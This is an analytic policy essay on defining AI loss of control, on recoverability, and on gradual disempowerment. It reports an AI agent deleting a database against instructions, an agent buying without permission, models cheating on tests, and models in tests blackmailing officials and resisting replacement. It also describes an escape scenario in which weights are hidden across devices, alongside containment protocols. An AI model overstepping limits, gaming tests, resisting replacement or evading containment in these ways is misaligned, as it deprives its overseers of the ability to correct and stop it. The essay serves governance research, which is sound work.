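# Irreversibility as the line between local and civilizational loss of control of AI

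## What does loss of control mean, and what is to be divided?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop one or more AI systems. The phrase covers events of very different sizes. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped an entire production database, the live data a service runs on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. (An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The damage was real, but regaining control of the agent was simple.

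Now suppose AI systems run the power grid, the food supply and the payment system, few people remember how to do this work without them, and no government or company can switch them off or redirect them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts such overdependence as loss of control: people lose survival skills or command of their infrastructure, or can no longer decide together to shut the systems off. But Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, point out that the deleted database also fits the wording of a leading definition. They found that older industries use the term just as loosely. Nuclear regulators, for example, apply it both to a runaway chain reaction like Chernobyl's and to a mislaid radioactive source.

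### Three wide definitions

The wide definition with the most practical force comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which gives companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under its AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only its Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies to the most advanced models and specifies four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists possible origins, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and misalignment, which is a tendency to act against the intentions or values of the people concerned.

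Which cases count depends on whether the "or" means that people must have lost all three abilities or that losing any one is enough. Stix and colleagues treat the second reading as the literal one, and on that reading the Replit case qualifies. So does the case in which OpenAI's agent Operator, told to find the cheapest option, bought it without asking. A model that cheats to get a high score on a test would also qualify, since its user cannot reliably direct it to do the task.

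Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant loss of control to include something as small as a single lost database, and they give two reasons. First, a systemic risk under the Code must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and a lost database would not meet that test. Second, they reviewed 130 works and found only twelve loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to price, the cheapest of which would cost about $30 billion. The first argument is stronger. They chose works about future AI progress, which are unlikely to describe a lost database, so its absence is weak evidence about what the phrase means. But the market requirement concerns the size of the effect. The Code lists difficulty of reversal only as one of six "contributing characteristics" of a systemic risk, so a loss of control that ended within a day could qualify if its effects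 were large enough.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went wider still in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that they introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. Under it the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely each is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes any loss-of-control scenario and any attempt at one. Such a scenario exists when an AI system meets at least one of seven conditions:

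- it acts against its instructions or programming;
- it departs from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- it alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- it operates beyond its intended scope;
- it pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- it subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- it otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last condition mentions harm, and none mentions how long the situation lasts or whether anyone can end it. Read literally, the first condition covers a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. A court might take the word "otherwise" to mean that all seven conditions require harm to humanity, but the text is unclear. The bill limits its scope by applying the duty to take part in testing only to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations,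 but it sets no comparable threshold for the size of the event.

The third wide definition comes from emergency planning. The UK government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how prepared governments and developers are for loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The word "potentially" includes near misses, which suits planners who have to act before a catastrophe. It also makes the boundary hard to draw, because whether the Replit case belongs depends on how bad one imagines it could have become.

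Some other definitions are narrower and require that control be hard or impossible to regain, which at once excludes the Replit case.

### Active and passive loss

The most common way to divide loss of control is by how people lose it. This distinction goes back to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for the thirty countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways.

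In an active loss, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine that ability, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do so, out of malice, to protect it from interference, or because they believe humanity ought to give way to AI. Researchers worry more about misalignment, where nobody intended the behaviour. Misalignment can arise in mundane ways. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. The system learned to go to that place, and when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and returned to the old spot. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes a more alarming case. Researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a fictional company,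 and under stress some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

Passive loss can happen without the AI system misbehaving. People hand over decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or they trust a system so much that they stop checking. Psychologists have long documented this complacency towards automated advice, which they call automation bias. Competition can also push a company or government to delegate more than it would like. If passive loss goes far enough, it becomes gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI, without any single takeover.

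Experts disagree on whether active and passive loss of control belong under one heading. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and cover part of the passive kind under risks to human autonomy. Passive loss also fits poorly with any definition based on an ability, such as the EU's, because the off switch may still work when people have merely stopped checking. They may not know when to use it, or may be unwilling to accept the consequences. Gruetzemacher is right to treat a collective inability to decide as a real loss, since a switch that no one is willing to press gives little control in practice.

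Active and passive loss of control both occur at every scale, so the distinction between them does not separate local losses from civilizational ones. An agent that disables one firm's monitoring software causes a small active loss, and a hospital department that approves whatever its scheduling software proposes, without checking it, suffers a small passive one. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that researchers use "loss of control" for a powerful AI's sudden breakout from a developer's laboratory, for gradual disempowerment, and for failures of current AI systems. A breakout and gradual disempowerment work in opposite ways, but either could deprive humanity of its future. A failure in a current system could work like either one and still end the same day.

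### Why anyone wants a division

Stix and colleagues warn of two opposite mistakes. If officials hear of a loss of control every time an agent misuses a database, they will learn to discount both the phrase and the threat. But some contained failures may be early signs of something grave, or "canaries in the coal mine" as Stix and colleagues put it, and officials may overlook them because they look like ordinary software faults.

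They propose reserving the term for severe events and giving small failures another name. This addresses the first mistake but risks encouraging the second. Incidents outside the category may also be left out of statistics and exempt from reporting duties, although an analyst would want to see a run of small incidents together. Keeping one term for both and distinguishing them with adjectives avoids this problem, provided that people actually use the adjectives.

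Local and civilizational loss of control also need separating because they call for different responses. An engineer with a backup can restore a deleted database, and the vendor can restrict what its agent may do. Gruetzemacher leaves such incidents out of his plan because catastrophic ones "merit different treatment and urgency", and he matches his proposed measures to the severity of the incident. At the lowest level he proposes closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems and automatic kill switches. At the highest he considers shutting down power and production infrastructure, across borders if necessary, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. No company could authorise that, so states would have to, using legal powers and agreements they had arranged beforehand.

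The preparations differ as well. Where regaining control is very costly but possible, Gruetzemacher wants plans for containment, for removing the threat and for recovery. Where it is impossible, a response plan is useless by definition, so the only useful work is hardening infrastructure and institutions in advance, either to prevent such a situation or to make it merely very costly to escape. Security services have begun to take an interest in the graver cases. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, spoke in October 2025 of future autonomous systems that might evade human control, though he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". But Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they asked governments to agree with developers on a shared definition. A good division would help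 supply that threshold if officials could apply it during an incident.

Some experts consider the graver kind of loss of control implausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control in their severe sense, though incidents the following summer made part of the evidence for that judgement outdated. This dispute is a reason to divide the term. A sceptic can accept that agents sometimes ignore instructions and deny that humanity will ever lose control of its future, but it is hard to say both when a single phrase covers the two.

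### The terms and the proposal

The terms *local* and *civilizational* describe how much control people have lost. A local loss affects some systems or organisations while the rest of society can still respond. A civilizational loss removes humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether suddenly or gradually.

Another pair of terms describes whether people can regain control. A loss is *recoverable* if people can regain control at a stated cost and within a stated time. The definition includes cost and time because many situations would be recoverable given a century and unlimited money. A loss is *irreversible* if no available action would restore control.

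Irreversible loss of control is different from irreversible damage. Barrett and colleagues draw on a safety engineering method that distinguishes a "hazard", a state of a system that can lead to harm, from a "loss", the harm itself. Most writers treat the absence of control as a hazard, although Barrett and colleagues also report the view that it is itself a harm. Irreversible damage can occur without irreversible loss of control. If a company has no backup, the data an AI agent deletes are gone for good even if staff stop the agent within minutes. The reverse is also possible, since an AI system that no one can stop may not have done any damage yet.

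The proposal is to call a loss of control local if people can recover from it and civilizational if it is irreversible. This does not follow from the definitions alone, and two kinds of case would count against it. The first is a loss that is irreversible but small, such as a copy of a model that runs indefinitely on a few untraceable machines and has little effect. The second is a loss that is vast but temporary. If a society spent twenty years under AI systems it could not redirect and then regained control, the loss would count as local under the proposed test, even though no one on Earth could have steered the future during those two decades.

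## Who draws the line at whether control can be regained?

Two proposals define loss of control partly by whether control can be regained. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and other scientists, uses this criterion to decide which events count as loss of control, while Gruetzemacher uses it to divide loss-of-control events into groups. Neither proposal calls the resulting groups local and civilizational, so anyone defending that distinction has to derive it from their wording, which has changed twice since 2024.

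### How the wording changed

The earliest version contained no test of whether control could be regained. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, described futures in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even after it has become clear that they are causing harm. This description depends mainly on whether society has lost control, so it excludes a single company that cannot rein in its own agent, no matter for how long, but arguably includes a society that cannot rein in its agents for one week.

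Bengio and colleagues rewrote the definition for the full *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Loss of control now requires both that AI systems have escaped everybody's control and that there is "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that its owner cannot stop does not qualify if a cloud provider can stop it. Barrett and colleagues present this definition alongside the one in the EU's Code of Practice, which contains neither condition. A model that ignores its operator for an afternoon can therefore meet the Code's definition, but it falls well short of the report's.

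Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the wording again in the second edition, published in February 2026. In the chapter on loss of control, they count a case only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They cover everyday cases, in which a system merely does something its developer or user did not want, in a separate chapter on reliability.

The revision was incomplete. The executive summary and glossary of the same edition still use "no clear path". The chapter begins by applying the cost wording to all loss-of-control scenarios, but a page later it describes scenarios with extremely costly or impossible recovery as the "particularly severe" ones, which implies that there are milder ones. The glossary defines passive loss separately, without a recovery test. The writers probably thought the old and new phrases were equivalent and saw no need to choose between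 them.

In July 2026 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) issued a second Singapore Consensus, based on a conference that May with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It also kept the older wording, again requiring "no clear path to regaining control". It applies the phrase more widely than the February report does, to people who passively cede control as well as AI systems that undermine it, to people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and to AI systems that gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

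Based on evidence from before the incidents of summer 2026, they considered AI capabilities still insufficient for a loss of control. They also reported that AI systems had used limited forms of these capabilities in some tests, for example to avoid being replaced. Both statements can be true because the definition of loss of control depends on whether control can be regained.

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues mention Conway and Moltbook, projects in which AI agents act with considerable independence and earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They write that some scientists fear such agents may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". The comparison fits the phrase "no clear path" because people can kill individual cane toads but have no workable plan for ridding Australia of them.

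### Does a very costly recovery count?

The old and new phrases sort some cases differently because "no clear path" depends on what people know, while "extremely costly or impossible" depends on what recovery would take, whether or not anyone has worked that out. The table applies both phrases to four situations in which an AI system is currently outside anyone's control. The last column shows whether the loss is irreversible.

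| Situation | "No clear path" | "Extremely costly or impossible" | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know how to stop the system, and doing so is cheap | Excluded | Excluded | No |
| A cheap fix exists, but nobody has found it yet | Included until someone finds it | Excluded | No |
| People know what would work, but it means weeks without networks or power | Excluded, if read literally | Included | No |
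| Nothing that anyone could do would work | Included | Included | Yes |

The third situation matters most. Suppose a government knows that switching off the country's networks for a month would stop the system, but also that doing so would wreck its supply chains. The path to regaining control is clear but ruinous. The 2025 wording, read literally, excludes this case, while the 2026 chapter expressly includes it. A defender of the older phrase could reply that "clear" means unobstructed, and that a path requiring a national network shutdown is not unobstructed. On this reading the two phrases nearly coincide, which would explain how both ended up in one document. But this reading is generous, and an official who must decide whether an event meets the definition may not adopt it. The newer wording is better on this point because it covers the case explicitly.

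It does worse on the second situation. In the first hours of an incident, engineers may have no idea how to stop a system that someone later stops by revoking a single password. Under the older phrase, this is a loss of control while it lasts, but under the newer one it was never a loss of control, although nobody could have known that at the time.

The change of wording also affects how loss of control relates to irreversibility. The phrase "no clear path" leaves it unclear whether the definition covers cases where recovery is possible but ruinous. The 2026 chapter includes cases where recovery is "extremely costly", and the word "or" separates them from cases where recovery is impossible. Only the impossible cases are irreversible, so it would be a mistake to cite the 2026 report as saying that loss of control is irreversible by definition. The chapter also gives no figure for "extremely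 costly", so even the threshold for counting a case as loss of control is a matter of judgement.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher made that "or" the first division of his framework. He adopted the 2026 definition because it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks. He took the idea of a taxonomy from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), where Stix and colleagues sort losses of control into three degrees. A planner using Gruetzemacher's taxonomy makes three decisions in turn.

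The planner first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher plans a response only for the costly cases because of how he thinks a response works. An AI system needs data centres, networks, electric power, factories and robots to operate at global scale. People contain it by cutting it off from enough of these, then remove the threat, and then rebuild. Every stage requires that people can still shut off this infrastructure. They can't if an AI system has gained what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, so anything useful has to happen before then.

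For the costly cases, the planner next asks whether the loss is adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial loss an AI system intentionally works against human control. An accidental loss grows out of the way AI systems and institutions fit together. Gruetzemacher's examples include overdependence, systems that interact too fast for anyone to intervene, and groups of agents whose automated competition drains the energy supply or the money markets. The two kinds call for different tools:

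- **Accidental losses** call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear plants shut down a reactor when it leaves its safe range. Gruetzemacher thinks that governments and companies could install similar devices for AI now, at little political cost.
- **Adversarial losses** call for escalation, an idea he borrows from nuclear strategy. Officials authorise one step at a time, each harsher than the last, and hold it until they have verified that the threat is gone.

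Verification matters because a system that seems contained may still be able to restart. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that has split its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among thousands of consumer devices. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the model once people begin to relax their precautions. If they reconnect the networks before removing the stored weights, they will have to contain the system again.

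The last decision is how severely to restrict infrastructure. Gruetzemacher distinguishes three classes of incident by the restrictions they justify. Class 0 justifies only measures at a single data centre. Class 1 justifies substantial restrictions on infrastructure, such as closing cloud regions or disrupting networks. Class 2 justifies a wide-scale emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. His rough rule is that officials should restrict infrastructure only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the restriction would do. A Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he reserves it for when people are about to lose power over their future.

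Gruetzemacher also sorts the costly cases into grids. For accidental losses, one axis shows how fast events move and how tightly systems depend on each other, and the other shows how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. The mildest corner is "sub-LOC" (sub-loss of control), where oversight has weakened or some autonomous function has failed, but "a straightforward path to regaining full control remains available". That condition is nearly the reverse of the 2025 test, so Gruetzemacher takes his definition from the newer wording and his lower limit from something very like the older one. He also places sub-LOC on a grid of extremely costly cases, although its description doesn't fit that category.

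The neighbouring corner, where events are just as slow but AI is deeply embedded, raises a harder problem. Gruetzemacher calls it "slow capture": over years, people come to depend on AI in critical sectors, and their skills and oversight mechanisms decay. He classes this as accidental and so assigns it to circuit breakers, reasoning that accidental dynamics stop once people break the links between systems. That is plausible for a trading spiral, but in slow capture people can no longer do the work themselves. Stopping the AI would also stop whatever it was running, and a workforce would have to be trained while those systems were down. Whether recovery was extremely costly or impossible would depend on how many people still remembered how to do the job. The definition he adopted was not meant for such cases, because Bengio and colleagues wrote their chapter in the 2026 edition only about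 active loss of control.

### Making the impossible merely costly

Some losses of control that would otherwise be irreversible can be made recoverable, and Gruetzemacher regards doing so as one of the most practical ways to reduce existential risk. He proposes that experts list every scenario in which people could not regain control, then find measures that would make recovery possible, even if it required sacrifices. Defenders would rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, so they would not need to outwit a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability. He takes the idea of relying on such limits from researchers at RAND.

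He gives two examples. Autonomous robots would stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from human-controlled infrastructure, and their hardware would enforce this so that software couldn't override it. Large power plants and grids would keep a physical rapid-shutdown mechanism that no cyberattack could bypass, and restarting them would require more than one person to authenticate on site. Measures like these would block attacks that are sure to work and leave a hostile AI system with riskier ones, such as persuading people to help it. Stricter monitoring of bioengineering equipment could remove another route, since many catastrophe scenarios involve an engineered pathogen.

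Closing off routes to an irreversible loss of control works only if the list of routes is complete, and a superintelligent AI would by assumption be better at finding routes than the people who compiled the list. Gruetzemacher grants that the list would have to be exhaustive, that experts would have to keep revising it, and that he does not know which organisation could manage the work. For his examples, he also assumes that systems now considered secure would withstand a superintelligent attacker, which is much of what sceptics would dispute. Even if these objections hold, each measure removes some routes to permanent loss of control and makes the remaining ones harder for an AI system to plan.

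Gruetzemacher also wants resilience that makes containment itself less harmful. If a country has secured its food and medicine supplies, its leaders can order a shutdown without expecting mass death, so they are more likely to order it in time. If nobody dares to accept the harm of a shutdown, control will not be regained, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it could have been. The boundary thus depends on a society's preparations as well as on the AI system, which makes it harder to say beforehand on which side a loss will fall.

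### Two candidate lines

Gruetzemacher's lowest class fits badly with his definition. Class 0 includes events that developers are "trivially able to arrest" without outside help, yet the definition covers only events where regaining control is at least extremely costly. He tries to reconcile them by adding that regaining control can be extremely costly in incidents of every class. That may be true of some Class 0 incidents, but it cannot be true of those that a developer can trivially stop.

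Gruetzemacher's own example suggests that the trouble comes from counting the cost of the harm, when the definition refers to the cost of regaining control. In the example, an AI agent in a data centre writes and spreads malicious software that exploits many flaws unknown to the makers of the programs it attacks. Someone detects this and terminates the agent. The software may already have done great damage, but control of the agent was easy to regain. Any further spread of the software is a consequence of the loss of control and does not prolong it, because ordinary software is not a general-purpose AI system.

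The simplest repair would be to move the easily stopped events into sub-LOC and keep Class 0 for incidents that are hard to end even though no one needs to touch critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher comes close to this in a footnote that ranks recovery from impossible to extremely costly, costly and less costly. A line could be drawn at either of two points in this ranking. The 2026 definition uses the lower point, between easy and extremely costly recovery, to decide what counts as loss of control. Gruetzemacher stops planning a response at the upper point, between extremely costly and impossible recovery.

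The lower line does not match the distinction between local and civilizational loss, because a loss can be extremely costly to recover from without being civilizational. If several governments ended an incident by shutting down their networks for a month, the recovery would be extremely costly, so the incident would lie above the lower line. But humanity would have kept its ability to steer its future, since the governments recognised the danger, agreed on a remedy and carried it out. A single company might likewise have to replace every computer it owns to get rid of a rogue agent, which could bankrupt the company and leave everyone else unaffected.

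The upper line does better because it puts both of these cases on the local side. "Local" is a strange word for a shutdown across several countries, and it fits only in the sense that enough of society could still respond. The line is also less sharp than it looks. One sure way to neutralise an AI system, Gruetzemacher mentions, is to leave the containment measures in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but never reconnecting the networks. People would then have regained control of the AI by giving up the internet for good. Under his scheme this is an extremely costly recovery, but some people living through it might not call it a recovery.

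An irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction. Gruetzemacher notes that such losses would vary in severity, from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and that the resulting future would be locked in indefinitely. This fits the definition of a civilizational loss, since people can live for centuries in a world they have no power to change.

Gruetzemacher has less support for expecting irreversible losses in general to have consequences on this scale. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that computer viruses have long multiplied almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse, so an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". Gruetzemacher's grid for adversarial losses includes a similar case, which he classes as extremely costly: a swarm of modestly capable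 agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices. If the swarm proved impossible to eradicate, it would cross the upper line, but people might still live with it as they live with viruses, by filtering, patching and accepting some losses.

A loss of control is civilizational when society can never regain its ability to decide and act, so the upper line matches the distinction only if "impossible" refers to regaining that ability. If people can never recapture particular copies of a model but can still limit what those copies do, the loss is less serious.

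## What would have to be regained, by whom and at what cost?

People who learn to live with a rogue model by filtering and patching have kept society's ability to choose its goals and reach them, but they have not regained command of the AI system. Recovery can refer to either of these, and it can also mean ending the harmful process that the system began or repairing the damage. An event can be over in one of these senses and permanent in another, so a threshold based on recoverability has to specify which sense it uses.

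### Four meanings of recovery

Suppose an electricity company that supplies four million people uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand. The agent can start generators and open or close switches at substations, and its operators have told it to protect a large generator. One January evening it disconnects substations to protect the generator, and it ignores instructions to stop. The remaining lines carry too much current and shut off automatically, which overloads other lines. A blackout spreads across the region.

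After forty minutes, staff revoke the agent's passwords, and it can do nothing more. The company has regained command of the AI system, but the blackout spreads for another hour because overloaded lines keep failing without the agent. Crews might instead halt the blackout by isolating lines by hand while the agent was still running on a server that nobody could reach. That would end the harmful process, but the agent could start another as soon as the crews reconnected the lines. Stix and colleagues classify both problems as persistence.

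By morning, power surges have ruined six large transformers, and thirty people who relied on medical equipment at home have died. The company can replace the transformers within two years, but the deaths make part of the damage irreversible, even though the agent and the blackout both stopped the same night.

The company can also repair the damage without regaining control. It might replace every transformer and restore power to every house, but leave the grid in the charge of an agent it cannot redirect, because nobody else can run it. Customers would notice nothing wrong, but the region would be unable to run its grid differently if it decided to.

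In the original story, society in the region can still choose a goal and reach it, although the transformers are missing and thirty people are dead. The government opens shelters, buys electricity from neighbouring regions and, a month later, bans AI agents from substations and enforces the ban.

A civilizational loss occurs when humanity as a whole loses the ability to decide and act. Recovering anything else depends on this ability, because somebody has to decide to revoke the passwords, send out the crews and pay for the transformers, and other people have to do the work.

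### Control as setting and reaching goals

Most definitions of loss of control refer to control over an AI system, which is too narrow for this purpose. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely say what control is. They define it without mentioning AI, as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. Success by luck does not count either, so someone who plans to win the lottery is not in control even if they win.

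Whoever sets the goals may be a person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control:

- Whoever is in control can set goals, and can replace them when they become unattainable. A deadlocked parliament cannot do this.
- They have a working control loop, which means that they sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then check the result.
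- They have enough capacity for the disturbances they face. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.
- The goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. If a delivery driver steals the parcels, the company has lost control of its deliveries.

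The electricity company fails on at least two counts. The agent's goal of protecting one generator conflicts with the company's goal of supplying the region. Even after staff have shut the agent out, the company cannot stop the blackout, even if its engineers can see what is happening and know what they want to do.

The thieving driver also illustrates Chin and colleagues' main claim, that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. The driver fully controls the truck while the company does not control its deliveries. A loss at one level may or may not spread upwards. If the iceberg had opened only four of the Titanic's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but kept the ship afloat. It opened five, and the ship sank. Most people aboard died, but some passengers still reached America, having lost only their luggage and some time.

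Chin and colleagues' account extends easily to a case they do not work through, in which an electricity company loses control during the blackout but the state keeps it. The company cannot reach its main goal and may not survive the winter. The state has other goals, such as keeping people alive and preserving public order, and it can still pursue them. Its emergency services keep it informed, its officials carry out its decisions, and it can bring in generators and engineers from regions that still have power. It may even take over the company.

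The state's position depends on some regions still having electricity. If every region used the same agent and it failed everywhere that evening, the state would have nowhere to send for help. Chin and colleagues report an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. A fault in one supplier's model could therefore disable many organisations at once, including some that would otherwise have helped the rest.

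This account has two weaknesses as a test of recovery. Chin and colleagues accept that it counts missing a train as a loss of control, so it doesn't indicate how serious a loss is. It also allows people to regain control by wanting less. Suppose the region gives up on continuous electricity and reliably delivers four hours a day instead. By this account it has regained control, but few residents would say that they had recovered. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by distinguishing control in general from control over a particular goal, and by warning against replacing good goals with worse ones. A test of recovery should also compare the range of goals people can achieve now with the range they could achieve before the loss. Chin and colleagues describe an irreversible loss at the scale of humanity in similar terms, as one that closes off options.

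The account separates control over AI from control over what people need, and this advantage outweighs these weaknesses. People can keep a secure food supply while an AI system they cannot stop is still at large. They can also lose their food supply through disruption caused by AI, even if no AI system gains control of it.

### Who, for how much, and by when

If control always belongs to someone, the statement "control can be regained" is incomplete until it specifies who would regain it and within what limits on cost and time. Changing any of the three can change whether the statement is true.

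Suppose that before staff revoked its passwords, the agent had corrupted 12,000 control devices in the region's substations. Technicians have to replace each device by hand, and one technician can replace two a day. The company's 100 technicians would need 60 days, but hospitals and waterworks have only enough fuel to run their backup generators for ten. The national government can add 900 technicians from the army and neighbouring grids, which would cut the work to six days. The devices cost €30,000 each, or €360 million, and the extra crews cost another €40 million.

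| Who acts | Cost limit | Time limit | Can they regain control of the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | €500 million | 10 days | Yes, in 6 days for €400 million |
| The company alone | €500 million | 10 days | No, it needs 60 days |
| National government | €300 million | 10 days | No, the devices alone cost €360 million |
| National government | €500 million | 3 days | No, it needs 6 days |

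The agent, the devices and the blackout are the same in all four rows. An official who called the loss recoverable and a journalist who called it irrecoverable could both be right if they had different time limits in mind. These limits need not be arbitrary, since the ten days come from the hospitals' fuel tanks. A patient whose ventilator has an eight-hour battery has a much shorter limit, and a finance ministry might accept a longer one.

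The proposal to call a loss of control civilizational if it is irreversible must specify who would have to reverse it. If that were only the company, a loss would count as civilizational once the company ran out of money to reverse it, even if others still could. The relevant actor must therefore be society in the widest sense, meaning anyone anywhere who could restore control.

Removing the limits on cost and time creates the opposite problem, because almost anything short of extinction would then count as local. Somebody could reverse many losses, but only too late or at too high a cost. Unless its defenders add limits of their own, the proposal counts all of these losses as local because they are not strictly irreversible.

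The cost of trying to regain control also includes any further harm the attempt might cause. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI system for monitoring a border with an untrusted neighbour starts making too many errors. The government feels it has lost control of the border and sends battle-ready troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbour sees this as an act of aggression, and fighting breaks out. The original fault was modest and engineers could fix it, but a war is much harder to undo. Chin and colleagues compare this to a driver who brakes hard in a skid and sends the car into a spin.

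### Losing control without an event

Unlike the blackout, which began on a particular evening, some of the gravest scenarios have no starting date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the future without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in AI capabilities.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The researchers think these systems' dependence on people may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep them content. States funded by oil have less reason to do so, and tend to listen to their citizens less. Even a dictator needs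 soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order.

If AI systems do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and guard the state, people lose both kinds of influence at once. In the United States, labour's share of national output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which it falls towards zero. In the milder version, people remain rich, perhaps because they own capital or receive a basic income, but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible". Gruetzemacher's slow capture, in which people come to depend on AI in critical sectors, covers part of the same process.

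People could undo each step towards this outcome when they took it, but such steps can add up to something they cannot undo. Suppose the electricity company has an AI system that works perfectly this time. The company employs 200 dispatchers who know how to balance the grid by hand, and it needs 60 of them to cover every shift. It buys the AI system and stops hiring, and 20 dispatchers retire each year. In the first year, the company could return to human operation by the next morning. After seven years it has exactly 60 dispatchers, and after eight it has 40, which is too few. The company did nothing different in the eighth year, and no component failed. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on safety engineering, note that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard.

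At this point the company depends on the AI system and has lost the skill to replace it. It can still recover by training new dispatchers while the system runs the grid, provided that neighbouring companies have dispatchers who can teach them. But the neighbours have the same reason to save money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms that insist on close human oversight may lose out to competitors that do not. People also stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, even if the machines cannot do the work yet. A company that kept its dispatchers would pay their salaries every year, while much of the benefit would go to other companies in an emergency. If every company lets its dispatchers go, nobody is left to train new ones, and humanity as a whole cannot get help from outside the way a company can from the state or a state can from its neighbours.

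Correcting one part of the problem may make another worse. If AI takes people's jobs, a government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. The payments would relieve poverty but weaken citizens' influence over the one institution that could still reverse the change.

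There is some evidence of skill loss, though it concerns individuals over short periods. Chin and colleagues cite research in which doctors who continually used AI during endoscopies became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They also cite an experiment in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant until researchers withdrew it without warning. They then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. These results suggest that dependence can begin quickly, but they do not show that it lasts.

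In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and it let its workforce shrink. The quality of service then fell, especially in unusual cases, and in 2025 the company started hiring again. It could do this because many people outside Klarna still knew how to answer customer complaints. If every employer had made the same change twenty years earlier, Klarna would have had to train people from scratch.

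Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way small harms can add up. She contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On the decisive route, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe. This is the kind of catastrophe the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

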